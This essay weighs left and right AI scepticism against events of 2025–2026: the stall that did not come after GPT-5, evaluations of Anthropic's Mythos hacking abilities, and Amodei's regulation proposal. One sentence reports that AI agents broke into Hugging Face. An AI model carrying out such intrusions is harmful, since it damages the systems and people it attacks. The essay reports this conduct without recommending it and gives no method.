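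Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly took Kagan-Kans's side, though for a different reason. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaigns for AI rules in California. She thinks it makes no political difference whether artificial general intelligence is near, because AI is already changing society. But she considers dismissing the technology a liability, since a movement can't tell people an inspiring story about something it has called unimportant. Doubt could therefore lead to inaction in practice, because sceptics might support every rule Bracy wants and still find it hard to get anyone else excited about those rules.

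Others disagree about how much to prepare before anyone knows what AI will do. The writer Freddie deBoer argued that a very big change won't need "hype men" to get people's attention. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* replies that the change might come suddenly, which would leave no time to think.

### Whom the essays describe

Essays like these can show that somebody reasons in a certain way, and they often explain the reasons better than a survey could. But because their writers choose whom to quote, readers can't use them to estimate how many people reason that way.

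Max Read, a technology writer who calls himself an AI sceptic, noticed this problem in March 2025, when he called it "an open question" whom the columns against AI scepticism were answering. Newton had named Marcus and then partly taken it back. The statistician Nate Silver seemed to be replying to two tweets, and the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein named nobody. Read thought their real target was a dismissive mood on social media. Such a mood may well exist, but nobody has measured it. Kagan-Kans cites a post with more than 70,000 likes which says that ChatGPT only "autocompletes sentences", but the likes don't show who liked it or whether they also dismiss AI's dangers.

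A single magazine can also publish different views on AI. *The New Republic* is on Kagan-Kans's list because it published the claim that chatbots can't think. In September 2026 it published *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, in which Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying AI needed no regulation.

Left-wing essayists are a poor guide to left-wing voters. That same month, liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Kagan-Kans acknowledges a gap between intellectuals and politicians, and quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said constituents came to him worried about what AI can do rather than dismissing it.

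### The stall that didn't come

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. That autumn, *n+1* predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall", and that the bubble would burst. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) also took GPT-5 as a sign that expectations had been far too high.

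Some on the right drew similar conclusions. Fortune (2025) reported that, days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". One of his reasons was that AI had not spiralled out of control. But few people had predicted that it would do so by August 2025, so this was weak evidence against the danger.

AI progress didn't stall. Within weeks of the *n+1* article, companies released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Kagan-Kans credits with making AI capable of changing daily life. By April 2026, AI's ability to attack software was several months ahead of where the trend since early 2025 would have put it. That summer, AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

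The failed prediction weakens the position of sceptics who saw no need for rules for AI because progress was about to stop, but Marcus's case for rules never depended on a stall. His technical claim is also narrower than "progress will stop", since he had said in 2024 that diminishing returns "doesn't mean zero improvement". In a 2026 interview, Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he maintains that pure language models won't reach artificial general intelligence and that companies have quietly added the symbolic methods he recommends, which use explicit rules. He may be right, but this makes his view hard to test, because he can credit any improvement to the symbolic methods and blame any lack of it on the language model.

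### Was the Mythos warning marketing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned the public and told customers that it had an extraordinarily powerful product.

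Sceptics had good reason to be cautious at first, because they couldn't test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that it was "probably not as bad as they say", and a friend of his who works in cybersecurity suspected it was overhyped. But Marcus also wrote that "AI doesn't need to be AGI [artificial general intelligence] to cause harm", praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government control over what companies release. Another friend had told him that outsiders couldn't tell justified alarm from advertising, so they needed the government to check.

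The British government's AI Security Institute soon provided independent evidence. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it found the model "a step up" from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But as Tom Quinn reported, the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin was "50/50" on whether they had been, even though he had more reason than most to defend the warning, having helped publicise it in a video for 80,000 Hours.

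Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. The research group split Anthropic's claim in two, treating finding a flaw in software as a separate skill from exploiting it, for example to run a program on somebody else's computer.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally good, and Epoch AI explains how they could have done so in good faith. Some had seen results from an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which made it impossible to measure the gap between them.

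The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a very thoroughly checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws and that its abilities weren't just "hype", but that earlier models had been very good at it too.

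Anyone who dismissed the warning as false because it was good publicity would have been wrong about exploits. But believing all of it might have led people to overestimate the advance in finding flaws. By June, people could judge the claim by test results from several organisations instead of having to rely on Anthropic's motives.

### "Regulatory capture"

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law for companies that build the most advanced AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists its main points. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept independent audits, and have evaluators working inside the company. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry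 gets the rules written in its own interest.

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took the plan and similar statements from other companies as a confession that the companies don't trust themselves to control AI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them, then added that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position". Support from several large rivals is consistent with either reading, since they might agree on rules because the danger is real or because the rules would keep out newcomers.

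The plan's terms are a better guide to who would benefit. Audits take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large company's, so they favour Anthropic unless the law exempts small companies. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the most to gain from using each new model quickly. The danger could be real regardless of which companies benefit.

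Critics who distrust Amodei also disagree about what should happen next. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to their request for relief from competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process. He preferred product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. That preference implies that AI can do harm. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

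Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the same proposal but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Amodei's fear is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to go public. He compares evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed, and he wants the government to enforce the rules. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block models. Noah, in *The New Republic*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't design.

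All three men distrust the companies. Sacks trusts markets and courts to restrain them, while Karpf and Noah want the government to do it. Distrust of the companies is compatible with either policy, and neither policy means doing nothing.

### From "bubble" to "harmless"

Shares in AI companies can crash without any setback in the technology, even though a crash can look like proof that AI was hype all along. Suppose investors expect an AI company to earn $10 billion a year and value it at 30 times that, or $300 billion. Then a rival gives away an equally good model, which halves the expected profit, and rising interest rates lead investors to pay only 20 times profit. The company is now worth $100 billion, two-thirds less than before, although its AI is just as capable and more people can use a model that good.

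A crash would still be some evidence about capability, because disappointing technology is one possible cause. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that AI will keep improving fast, and that a crash is 40% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. After a crash, they should lower their estimate of the chance of fast improvement from 60% to 50%. Newton reasoned similarly in the other direction, treating the industry's planned spending as a sign that companies had "already seen something real". That inference is fair if given little weight, since investors have also put a lot of money into failures such as the cryptocurrency boom. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the industry's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency had damaged its credibility.

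A crash could also slow AI development by leaving companies with less money for chips, which would delay any danger from more powerful systems. Kagan-Kans thinks a crash probably wouldn't stop development. It would do even less to reduce the danger from systems that already exist. A bankrupt company's creditors could sell its models to a less careful owner, and criminals who had already downloaded a free model would still have it.
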